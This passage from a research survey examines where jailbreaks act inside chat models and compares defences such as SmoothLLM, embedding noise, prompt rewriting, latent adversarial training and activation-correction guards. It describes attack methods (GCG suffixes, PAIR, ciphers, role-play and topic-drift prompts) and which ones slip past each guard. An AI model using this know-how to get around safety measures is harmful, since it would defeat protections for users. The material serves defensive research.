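| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs, 7B and 8B | Refusals after copying weights | Plain harmful requests | Feed-forward weights, especially layers 8–11 |

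### Distance, separability and causal effect

Gao et al. and Zhou et al. seem to disagree about the early layers. In Gao et al.'s plots, harmful and harmless prompts overlap in most layers, and they conclude that no linear boundary separates the two groups. Zhou et al. separate such prompts almost perfectly with several classifiers, one of them linear. The two papers used different prompts, but their results could differ even on the same prompts.

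A two-dimensional plot can hide a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that a linear classifier finds easily. Suppose the means of the two groups are 4 units apart along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along it. Both groups also vary along two other directions with a standard deviation of 50. A plot that preserves the largest distances will show those two directions, and the groups will overlap completely. A linear classifier can use the first direction instead, where a boundary halfway between the means gets about 98% of prompts right.

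Separation can also improve without the difference growing. If the gap stays at 4 units from one layer to another while the standard deviation along that direction falls from 4 to 1, accuracy rises from 69% to 98%. A study that measured only distance would miss this large change in separability.

Even within one study, the most informative depth can depend on the measure. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their trend features worked best at intermediate depth, while the average entropy of the same prompts was most informative at the last layer.

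Causal tests show where editing a model's layers stops attacks. Gao and colleagues used an automated search to choose the layers for their guard, balancing the share of attacks stopped against the number of layers edited. The search mainly selected layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. This is evidence that edits at those depths are effective, at least against the GCG suffixes used in the search. It doesn't show that the attack caused its largest shift there, because an early edit also changes the input to every later layer.

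### How each measure treats length

Gao and colleagues also tried to measure how far activations have to move before refusal breaks down. They added vectors in random directions to the activations of harmful requests and found the vector length at which the model's defence weakened fastest. This length was between 10 and 20 units at the first layer and increased with depth. They describe this limit as a *safety boundary* that is tightest in the low layers.

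These are absolute lengths, so the result could be partly or entirely due to the residual stream growing with depth, as it does in other models. A random direction is also a poor substitute for one that an attacker found by searching.

Hoffend and Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of length by using cosine distance, but cosine distance can rise even when activations move no further apart. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 2 units apart, and their cosine distance is only 0.02 because they share a large first component. If a later layer reduces that component to 2, the activations are still 2 units apart, but their cosine distance is 0.4, or 20 times as large. A sharp rise near the output could therefore mean that the last layers shrink a component that all prompts share. Neither study distinguishes this from a real increase in the difference between prompts.

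### Different attacks

The word "jailbreak" covers different inputs in these studies. Zong and colleagues and Nikolenko and colleagues used harmful requests with no attack. Gao and colleagues combined seven methods, including suffixes, prompts written by another model, and requests disguised as ASCII art. They reported a similar early shift for all seven.

Xu and colleagues found more variation between attacks. For CipherChat, which encodes the request in a cipher, and PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, successful and failed prompts diverged abruptly near the output. For MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages, and GPTFuzzer, which mutates ready-made templates, they diverged gradually from the middle layers onwards. In a plot of layer 5, successful prompts clustered by attack method, so activations in an early layer may show which attack a prompt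 uses long before those in later layers show whether it will work.

Which attacks succeed also depends on the model. In the main experiment of the attribution-graph study, Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted all 16 prompts that used override commands, invented personas, special modes, hypothetical framing or split personalities. The four prompts that succeeded all moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, for example from cooking to chemistry to explosives. If such prompts look harmless in early layers, this may be partly because they begin with harmless text.

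### The comparison decides much of the answer

A jailbreak prompt differs from an ordinary request in its topic, the wording the attack adds, and often the model's response. The prompts a study uses for comparison determine which of these differences it measures.

Zhou and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmless requests written by other AI models, so a classifier could use any of the three differences. Topic and wording are present in the text itself, so it is unsurprising that a classifier can separate the prompts in the first layers, and it may do so without detecting anything specific to harm. Xu and colleagues compared different outcomes of the same attack and found the difference in later layers. The two results are compatible if early layers distinguish the texts and later layers determine the response.

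Nikolenko and colleagues tested how the choice of harmless prompts affects the result. With ordinary chat prompts, their best measure had an AUROC of 0.94 in Llama. When they switched to harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which deliberately resemble harmful requests, the AUROC fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma, meaning that the harmless prompts usually scored higher than the harmful ones. They conclude that the measure detects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. The peak at 50 to 85% of depth therefore reflects prompt structure.

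The attribution-graph study has a similar limit. Its measure of how far an attack redirects the computation predicted attack success when the harmless prompt and the attack shared a topic. The measure was exactly zero for all 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, such as polar bears and hacking. The two computations in each of these pairs shared no paths to compare, so the zeros carry no information about the attacks.

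Hoffend proposes putting jailbreak formatting around a harmless request as a control, which would help with any of these measures. If a false system message followed by a question about baking bread produced the same peak and decline, the pattern would have nothing to do with harm.

### Which token the researchers read

Most of these studies read activations at the end of the prompt, and Hoffend read them at a space added just after it. An attack reaches these positions only through attention, so it can be clearly present at the user's tokens in layer 3 and still be faint at the last token. The repairs Kumar and Ahuja found are consistent with this, because their location shifted from the user's message towards the template in deeper layers.

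Nikolenko and colleagues instead used every token in the prompt, so their measure is sensitive to length and layout. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request, the entropies over the request stay the same at every layer, and any change in the overall trend comes from the suffix and from where it joins the request. That could make a suffix easy to detect, but it would not show when the attack reaches the position where the model chooses its answer.

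Zong and colleagues transplant weights and do not read activations at any token. Weights act on every position, so a transplant that restores refusal could work by changing how the model processes the request, the template or the answer.

### What "where a jailbreak takes hold" can mean

If the phrase means the first layer at which a jailbreak is distinguishable from other prompts, that layer is among the first six. Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence, across ten chat models, and the early shift in Vicuna-7B agrees with it. But this is the easiest meaning to satisfy, since the text of a jailbreak already differs from that of an ordinary request.

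It can also mean the layer where the difference is largest, but the evidence doesn't give a general location for it. Gao and colleagues' results point to the low and middle layers, Nikolenko and colleagues' to a band in the second half, and Hoffend's to a layer about four fifths of the way through. Each result depends on the measure and comparison used, and changing either could move the peak.

A third meaning is the depth at which successful jailbreak attempts diverge from failed ones. Xu and colleagues place this mostly in the last layers. The outcome is easiest to see there, but the model's response may have become hard to change well before those layers.

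For a guard that edits activations, the relevant depth is where a change alters the answer. Zhou and colleagues show that an edit at layer 23 can turn refusal into compliance, while the search by Gao and colleagues favours edits in the first half of the network. Both can be true, because an attack that takes effect over many layers can be interrupted at more than one of them. Zong and colleagues identify where the model stores much of its ability to refuse, regardless of the attack.

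A more direct test would compare a successful and a failed prompt that use the same attack and make the same request. Researchers would copy the last token's activation from the failed prompt into the successful one, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the copy should have little effect, because attention would bring the attack in again from other tokens. The earliest layer at which the copy reliably restored refusal would mark the depth by which the attack has finished reaching the last token. Ben-Tov and colleagues made a similar swap for suffixes in the other direction, but at all layers at once.

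## Cleaning or randomising the input

A guard placed before the first layer can act on an attack before any layer amplifies it. The guard can try to remove what the attacker added, or try to alter the whole input at random, enough to disrupt the attack but not the meaning. Researchers tried both approaches first on image classifiers and later on chat models.

### Where the amplification argument began

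An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. To help explain this, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, can amplify a perturbation. The bound was 2.75 for the first layer and between 3 and 11 for each of the other seven. The product of these bounds, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps, allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of up to about 790,000.

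Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not prove that attacks exist, although small enough bounds rule them out. Their experiments on handwritten digits showed how much the direction of a change matters. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, made a classifier wrong every time. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, yet the classifier still got about half of them right.

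### A denoiser that removed the wrong noise

If layers amplify small perturbations, cleaning the image first seems an obvious remedy. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tested this on Inception v3, a classifier that labels 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. They placed a second network, the denoiser, in front of it. They first trained the denoiser to minimise the pixel difference between the cleaned image $\hat x$ and the original $x$:

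$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat x - x\rVert_1,$$

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences.

Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels reduced the classifier's accuracy to 14.4%. The denoiser removed 62% of the average pixel difference, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 13.8%.

To find out why, the researchers measured the relative perturbation at each layer of the classifier for 30 attacked images, using sums of absolute values instead of lengths. The small residue the denoiser left grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was almost as large as the perturbation from an uncleaned attack and much larger than the perturbation from random noise.

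They then trained the denoiser to match the classifier's output scores instead of the pixels:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \lVert f_{\text{logit}}(\hat x)-f_{\text{logit}}(x)\rVert_1.$$

Here $f_{\text{logit}}$ gives the classifier's output scores. The classifier stayed fixed. The denoiser still edited only the image, but its training now penalised whatever the later layers would amplify.

| Image given to the classifier | Perturbation in the pixels | Relative perturbation at the top | Accuracy |
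|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Small | Large | 14.4% |
| Cleaned to match pixels | Much smaller | Close to the uncleaned attack | 13.8% |
| Cleaned to match output scores | Larger than the uncleaned attack | Close to random noise | 69.2% |

The better denoiser left more pixel noise than the attack had added. It removed the attacker's changes imprecisely and added others that made the image easier to classify. Pixel distance weights all changes equally, whether later layers erase or enlarge them. Similarly, erasing the largest component in the earlier two-layer example barely shortened the final perturbation.

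Developers can therefore place a guard at the input but train and judge it by its effect near the output. The denoiser trained with Inception v3 also helped a different classifier, raising a ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% under similar attacks.

The experiment provides less evidence about attackers who know of the guard. Liao and colleagues call their main attacks "white-box", but these used only the classifier's internals and ignored the denoiser. Because the denoiser is also a neural network, an attacker with access to both could search for pixel changes that survive the cleaning. The pixel-trained version was more useful than it appears in the table. Against attacks computed on another classifier, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%, although the version trained on output scores reached 72.2%.

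### Cleaning inside the network

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, described the same growth and moved the cleaning into the network. Their pictures of features halfway through a ResNet show that attacked images activate regions with no relevant content. They added four blocks at different depths, each of which averages activations over the image and adds the result back to its input. The best version weights the average with a softmax, as attention does.

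Xie and colleagues trained the whole network on attacked images and tested it against attackers who could see all of it, including the new blocks. Against ten-step attacks, the blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7%, so most of the robustness came from the training. The evidence that perturbations grow through the layers is mostly visual, because they found it hard to compare noise between networks. Adding a block changes the size of all the activations, so the absolute size of the noise isn't comparable.

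These image studies are now dated, and they used convolutional networks rather than transformers. Their lesson about where to measure a guard's effect still applies to text, but their cleaning method does not directly apply, because a denoiser can slightly change a pixel's brightness but can only keep, delete or replace a word.

### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

Random noise offered another defence for images. A system adds different noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual Gaussian noise has no clear equivalent for text, and proposes removing random parts of the prompt instead. The best-known method for text alters characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, apply these steps:

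1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, often ten.
2. In each copy, alter a share $q$ of the characters at random. The method either inserts new characters, replaces scattered ones or replaces a consecutive run.
3. Let the model answer every copy, and use a judge to decide which answers are jailbroken. The judge can be a second model or a simple check for certain phrases.
4. Take a vote, and return a random answer from the winning side. The jailbroken side wins only if it has more than half of the votes.

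Suppose each of ten copies independently has a 30% chance of remaining jailbroken. The attack wins if at least six copies do:

$$\sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}\,0.3^{t}\,0.7^{10-t}\approx 0.047.$$

The vote cuts the attacker's chance of success from 30% to about 5%, but it can also raise it. If each copy has an 80% chance of remaining jailbroken, the attack succeeds 97% of the time.

The 30% chance of surviving an edit also has to apply to each jailbreak prompt separately. If three out of ten jailbreaks survive every edit and the other seven survive none, the average survival rate is still 30%. The vote fails on those three, so the attack success rate stays at 30% however many copies the system makes.

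Without a guard, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and scattered character replacements. Against PAIR, which rewrites prompts in readable language, it only halved the attack success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which random character edits do not provide, so they optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in for the guard. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one stand-in.

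### What the vote costs

Using ten copies requires running the model ten times for every prompt, including harmless ones. Fewer copies still help. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, GCG's success rate was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

The edits also damage ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Heavier edits can make the guard look less safe, because some judges counted it as a jailbreak when the model replied that its input was a series of unrelated words.

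A filter for improbable text can guard against gibberish suffixes with less computation than SmoothLLM. It scores the prompt once and does not alter it. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that such a filter caught every GCG prompt in their test and rejected fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. SmoothLLM's extra computation is therefore justified only if it stops attacks that the filter misses.

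If the judge in step 3 can reliably recognise harmful answers, a developer could withhold every answer it flags. This would guard the output without a vote.

### Why an optimised suffix breaks easily

GCG's search does not favour suffixes that still work after a character is changed. Changing one character can replace a whole token or split it into several, so a small edit to the text can change the embeddings a lot. In a suffix of 20 tokens with five characters each, altering 10% of the characters at random changes about eight tokens.

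Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee from this fragility. They call a suffix *k-unstable* if the attack fails when at least $k$ of its characters change and works otherwise. They use $k$, the prompt's length and the share of edited characters to calculate the chance that one copy is safe, then apply the binomial formula to get the chance that the vote is safe.

Real suffixes do not fail so abruptly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured success as they replaced more characters of GCG suffixes for Llama 2. Their fitted curve is

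$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

Attack success falls to about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. PAIR prompts need more changes for the same reduction.

They therefore allow each copy with at least $k$ changes a small chance $\varepsilon$ of remaining jailbroken. In their example, a 240-character prompt ends with a 100-character suffix, and the guard replaces 24 characters. On average, ten of the replacements fall in the suffix, and at least six do so about 98% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a copy has at most a 7% chance of remaining jailbroken, and a ten-copy vote would fail about twice in 100,000 cases.

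That figure is too optimistic as a guarantee for real attacks, because the definition requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for each suffix, while the curve gives an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix has a 5% chance of surviving, or that one suffix in 20 always survives. In the second case, the vote would fail on 5% of attacks. Testing each suffix with many random edits would distinguish the two cases.

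### Noise on the embeddings

Character edits often turn words into nonsense. Hase and colleagues instead leave the text unchanged and add random noise to the embeddings of the user's tokens. Their method, RESTA, runs the model on ten noisy copies of the input and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by vote. The model then finishes the answer without noise. Because answers tend to continue as they began, RESTA doesn't run ten copies for the whole answer. It needs no separate judge, but it needs access to the embeddings.

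Noise that only lengthens or shortens each token's vector, which the paper calls hard directional noise, gave a better trade-off against PAIR than noise in all directions. With noise in all directions, a standard deviation of 0.04 per entry was enough to stop GCG, while directional noise needed about 1.2. These settings are not directly comparable, because the first applies to each of the 5,120 entries in a Vicuna-13B token vector and the second applies to the vector's length. At these settings, noise in all directions adds a vector about 2.9 long, and directional noise typically adds one about 1.2 long.

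Normalisation may help explain why changing only a vector's length does less damage. The first attention block receives a normalised copy of the vector, which stays the same unless the noise is large enough to reverse the vector. The noise still changes the size of the token's own vector in the residual stream relative to what the layers add to it. Hase and colleagues did not test this explanation.

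The table gives attack success on Vicuna-13B with directional noise, along with AlpacaEval scores for harmless prompts.

| Guard | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 61.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 27.8% |
| RESTA, noise 0.4 | not listed | 50% | 60.5% |
| RESTA, noise 0.8 | 9% | not listed | 57.7% |
| RESTA, noise 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 50.3% |

At a noise level of 0.8, RESTA stopped about as many GCG attacks as SmoothLLM and did far less damage to ordinary answers. When the researchers kept RESTA's token-by-token vote but replaced the noise with character edits, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time. This suggests the noise matters as well as the vote.

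RESTA's noise still makes ordinary answers worse. At a noise level of 1.0, the model followed precise instructions, such as a required word count, on 27.5% of prompts, down from 47% without the noise. The attack prompts came from a public collection and were not adapted to RESTA. An attacker who knows about the noise could search for a suffix that works across many noisy copies.

If ordinary prompts lie deep inside stable regions and fragile attacks lie near the edges of those regions, moderate noise would disturb the attacks first. That would explain RESTA's results, but nobody has measured how far the same prompts lie from the edges. Developers can also train the model on perturbed embeddings, so that it needs no noise when it runs.

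### Rewriting the prompt

*Semantic smoothing* replaces random edits with rewrites that should keep the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because character edits give only moderate protection against PAIR and make ordinary answers worse. The system corrects, paraphrases, summarises or translates several copies of the prompt, then takes a vote as in SmoothLLM. A small network can learn which kind of rewrite suits each prompt.

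*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method, DR-Smoothing, alters random characters or words and then rewrites the damaged text. If the vote accepts the request, the model answers the original question, so the edits cannot spoil the answer. The table gives the paper's results for Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column is accuracy on harmless instructions. Both rewriting methods use the learned choice of rewrite.

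| Guard | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Rewriting accounted for most of the improvement over SmoothLLM. Adding random edits before the rewriting step lowered PAIR's success by only another 2 points. With ten copies, DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt, versus 0.7 seconds for a single run. When PAIR attacked the guarded model directly, its success rose from 20% to 22% against DR-Smoothing and from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM.

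The guarantee in the paper's title depends on a doubtful assumption. For ten copies and a 95% chance of overall success, the theorem requires each altered copy to be safe at least 89% of the time, although the exact calculation requires only about 70%. The larger problem is knowing whether edits make copies safe at all. Lin and colleagues assume that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the share of edited text, and they call the slope a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only sets a maximum rate of change, so it does not ensure that refusals rise. The guarantee therefore holds only for attacks that edits are already known to break.

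### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

A jailbreak that relies on its meaning has no fragile string for random edits to break. If a request to play a scientist without safety rules has a few misspelled words, a model trained on messy internet text can usually still understand it. A faithful paraphrase also preserves the role-play.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this with 100 such jailbreaks from public sources, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a guard, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing, so neither guard helped on average.

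Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a guard, so only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 could improve. Their average refusal rate was 40% without a guard, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47% with semantic smoothing. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38% but lowered Granite's from 56% to 49%.

Pratap and colleagues blame SmoothLLM for the 14-point rise in Phi-4's attack success rate. They may be right, because an edit can garble a word that would have triggered a refusal, and a vote can then magnify the effect. But Phi-4's rate was also 13 points lower than without a guard, at 11%, when they tested a filter for improbable text that detected none of the jailbreaks and so could not have blocked any. If repeated tests differ this much for other reasons, the rise is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm. The results are better evidence that neither SmoothLLM nor semantic smoothing gives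 large, consistent protection against these prompts.

PAIR prompts are also readable, yet SmoothLLM halved their success on Vicuna, and rewriting them reduced it much further. One possible reason is that PAIR revises a prompt only until it works, so some of its prompts may only just work and could fail after almost any change. Prompts that people share publicly may be more likely to still work after being reworded, because many users have already tried them in different forms.

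Rewriting can also remove part of an attack. One of the PAIR prompts tested by Lin and colleagues tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure" and a phrase of agreement. A summary may drop that instruction and make the harmful request easier to recognise, but it may also keep a fictional setting that the request depends on. The more faithfully a rewrite preserves the meaning of ordinary prompts, the more likely it is to preserve a jailbreak that works through its meaning.

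## Correcting activations at different depths

Unlike a guard that edits the prompt, one that changes activations can act after the model has combined the words, and a developer can place it at any layer. The most useful experiments vary only the guard's depth, but there are few of them, and their guards have different aims. Some try to restore the activations of the original prompt, while others push the model towards refusal whatever the attack did.

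### Training on perturbed activations

In adversarial training, a developer searches for the change to an input that does the most damage and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. With text this is slow, because the search has to try out whole tokens. Perturbing the numbers inside the model is faster. Split the model into a first part $f$ and a second part $g$. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

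where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal L$ is the error on the correct answer $y_i$, and $\epsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation $\delta_i$. If $f$ is only the embedding table, this is *embedding-space adversarial training*. If $f$ also includes one or more layers, it is *latent adversarial training*.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied latent adversarial training to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Earlier work had perturbed the attention of much smaller models. They argue that perturbing a hidden layer can produce states that no known input produces, so training may cover failures that developers have not found. They tried several layers and chose a relatively early one for transformers.

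For text, latent training had only a small advantage over embedding training. The text experiment used DeBERTa, a 24-layer model trained to recognise descriptions of injuries, with latent perturbations applied at layer 3. The model was then tested on ordinary texts and on deceptive texts that people had written. Latent training improved the trade-off between accuracy on the two by 1.1% more than embedding training did. For an image classifier facing unfamiliar attacks, the corresponding figure was 68%.

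### Embeddings compared with hidden layers

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on classifiers built from larger language models. Each model has a linear classifier attached to the last token's final vector and is trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacker adds a ten-token GCG suffix to a review to try to flip the label. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 reviews.

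| Training | Share of weights trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| On GCG suffixes | 100% | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| On perturbed embeddings | 0.6–1% | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| On perturbed hidden activations | 100% | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Low-rank correction | 0.007–0.02% | 15% | 26% | 33% |

Perturbing hidden activations gave the lowest attack success rate in all three models, but the embedding and hidden versions differed in more than depth. The embedding version trained small add-on matrices on a compressed copy of the model, while the hidden version trained every weight. The hidden version also perturbed only the last 20 tokens, where the attacker puts the suffix, and its reported result is the best from a search over layers and perturbation sizes. On Llama, the difference is about eight successful attacks versus two, which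 could be chance, but the gap on Qwen is too large to be chance.

The best layers in that search were early ones, layer 4 in Llama and Pythia and layer 8 in Qwen. This agrees with the choice of Casper and colleagues. But this result is about where to put perturbations during training, not where to put a guard, because no separate mechanism runs at layer 4 once training is over.

Training on hidden perturbations can also be a poor substitute for training on adversarial text. On a password-matching task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, where a ten-token suffix is a large change, GCG still succeeded against Pythia 88% of the time after latent training, compared with 4% after training on GCG suffixes.

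### A correction in 64 directions

The low-rank correction in the table is a guard with a definite depth. He and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and insert one trained step after a chosen layer, a technique called *representation fine-tuning*. It replaces each selected token's vector $h$ with

$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The step replaces the vector's coordinates along these directions, $Rh$, with new values, $Wh+b$, and leaves the component perpendicular to them unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ so that the classifier is right both on ordinary reviews and on reviews whose activations have been perturbed in the worst way found.

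On Llama, with the correction at layer 8, GCG succeeded less often when the correction could edit more directions. Its success rate was 94% with 4 directions, 87% with 16, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. Even 64 directions is under 2% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

To save computation, the researchers searched for the training perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. This made the guard slightly weaker on Pythia, where GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%. The depth and window experiments below also use Pythia.

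### Why protecting the last token is not enough

The classifier reads only the last token, but correcting that token alone has a weakness, because in the next attention layer it collects information from the uncorrected tokens before it.

Suppose the guard restores the last token perfectly after some layer, and each earlier suffix token $t$ keeps a perturbation $\delta_t$. If the last token gave token $t$ the attention weight $a_t$ before the attack and gives it $a'_t$ now, its attention output changes by

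$$\sum_{t<T} a_t V\delta_t \;+\; \sum_{t\le T}(a'_t-a_t)\,Vh'_t,$$

where $T$ is the last position, $V$ is the head's value matrix and $h'_t$ is token $t$'s vector after the attack and the correction. As before, the first sum comes from moved values and the second from moved weights. The theorem of He and colleagues states that the output moves at least as far as the length of the first sum minus the largest possible length of the second.

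If the guard removes the whole perturbation at the last token of a ten-token suffix, the other nine tokens are still perturbed, and the next layer perturbs the last token again through attention. If each of the nine gets 5% of the attention and carries a perturbation of length 2 in the same direction, and $V$ preserves lengths, the first sum has length $9\times0.05\times2 = 0.9$.

The theorem guarantees this leak only if the shifts in attention cannot cancel it. The paper derives a condition for that but does not check whether it holds in a trained model. Attention can respond strongly to small changes, so the guaranteed minimum may often be below zero, in which case the theorem does not guarantee a leak, though one can still occur.

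A second theorem covers a guard that corrects the last $L$ tokens. If this window contains the whole attack and the guard brings every token in it to within $\varepsilon$ of its original vector, the attention output at the last token changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(B_V + M_V L_\alpha(B_Q + L B_K)\big).$$

Here $B_V$, $B_Q$ and $B_K$ limit the gains of the value, query and key matrices, $M_V$ limits the length of the value vectors, and $L_\alpha$ measures how easily the attention weights change. If all of these are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is 1.2 for a 10-token window and 2.2 for a 20-token window. So the theorem supports covering the whole suffix but not extending the window beyond it. It assumes an accurate correction but doesn't show that training will find one.

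Both results describe the single attention layer after the guard, and they have the same form at every depth. They justify the window, but they don't help decide whether to place the guard in an early or late layer.

### Widening the window and moving the guard

The experiment on Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, agrees with the theory about the window. Without a guard, GCG succeeded 97% of the time. With a guard at layer 12, it succeeded 61% of the time when the guard corrected only the last token and 26% when it corrected the last 20. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not change.

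Correcting only the last 20 tokens also helps when the adversarial text comes earlier in the input. The researchers placed the ten adversarial tokens 90% of the way through each review. In a 300-token review, that leaves about 30 tokens after the insertion point, so most or all of the adversarial text lies outside the 20-token window. The guard still cut GCG's success from 58% to 34%, presumably by correcting part of what attention had carried into the window. With the adversarial tokens at the beginning, attacks succeeded only about a quarter of the time even on the unguarded model, and the guard made almost no difference (26% against 24%).

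The researchers then kept the 20-token window and moved the correction to other depths. GCG succeeded much more often against a late correction than against an early or middle one. Random suffixes did too, but the difference was smaller. This is direct evidence that depth matters for this guard, though it comes from one small model and one task.

GCG computed its gradients through the correction, so it searched for suffixes that defeat the guarded model. But it ran for only ten rounds, and He and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to later work. Their classifiers also lack the template tokens of a chat model, where a window would have to reach back past those tokens to cover the suffix.

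### Reversing what a layer adds

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested a guard for chat models at several depths. It needs no training and no refusal direction. While the model writes its answer, the guard repeats these steps for every new token:

1. At the detection layer, measure how widely attention is spread, using its entropy over recent tokens.
2. Subtract the same measure for the end of the prompt, along with a small margin.
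3. Divide the result by its typical recent size, pass it through a steep S-shaped function, and average it with earlier steps. This gives a signal $C$ between 0 and 1.
4. At the intervention layer, multiply what the layer adds to the last eight tokens by $\omega = 1-9C$, but never by less than −1.

When $C$ is 0, the layer works as usual. When $C$ is 0.11, $\omega$ is 0, which is the same as skipping the layer for those tokens. When $C$ is 0.22 or more, $\omega$ is −1 and the guard subtracts what the layer would have added.

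With the published settings, the guard starts more like a switch than the adaptive damping the paper describes. The running estimate of typical size begins at zero and adds 8% of the first squared deviation. A positive first deviation $d$ is therefore divided by $\sqrt{0.08}\,d$, which gives 3.5 however small $d$ is, unless it falls below a numerical floor. The S-shaped function maps 3.5 to almost exactly 1, so $C$ becomes 0.5 and the guard fully reverses the layer at the first token.

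Most of the guard's improvement depends on reversing the layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unguarded model blocked 38% of prompts from seven kinds of attack, and the full guard blocked 97%. A guard with $\omega$ restricted to zero or above, which could weaken or skip the layer but not reverse it, blocked 42%.

Dang and colleagues then varied the detection and intervention layers separately. The first number in each cell below is the share of attacks blocked, averaged over GCG and a set of hand-designed jailbreaks. The second is the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Without a guard, the model blocked 60.5% of these attacks and refused 7.2% of the harmless prompts.

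| Detection layer | Intervene at 8 | At 12 | At 16 | At 24 | At 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.5 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.0 | 97.5 / 11.2 | 96.0 / 5.6 | 98.0 / 98.8 |
| 12 | – | 99.0 / 1.2 | 99.0 / 11.2 | 98.0 / 7.6 | 99.0 / 98.8 |
| 16 | – | – | 99.0 / 10.8 | 94.0 / 6.4 | 97.5 / 98.8 |
| 24 | – | – | – | 95.0 / 6.8 | 100.0 / 96.8 |
| 32 | – | – | – | – | 96.0 / 96.4 |

The choice of detection layer makes little difference. With intervention at layer 24, for example, the guard blocked 94 to 98% of attacks regardless of which layer's attention it read. The choice of intervention layer has a much larger effect, though mostly on harmless prompts.

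Over-refusal does not rise steadily with the depth of the guard. Layer 24, three quarters of the way through the model, had less over-refusal than layer 16, and only layer 32, the last, did very badly. The differences among the other layers are hard to interpret because the researchers tuned the remaining settings only with the guard at layer 12. Layer 12's low rate of 1.2% represents three prompts out of 250.

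At layer 32, the guard blocked 96 to 100% of attacks, but it also blocked 96 to 99% of harmless answers. He and colleagues saw a different failure, in which a late correction let attacks through. The guard's evaluation counts any answer without real content as a refusal, so the blocked harmless answers may be largely garbled text, which would also count as a blocked attack. Garbled text would be unsurprising, since reversing the last layer's contribution changes the scores for the next token and leaves no later layer to absorb the damage.

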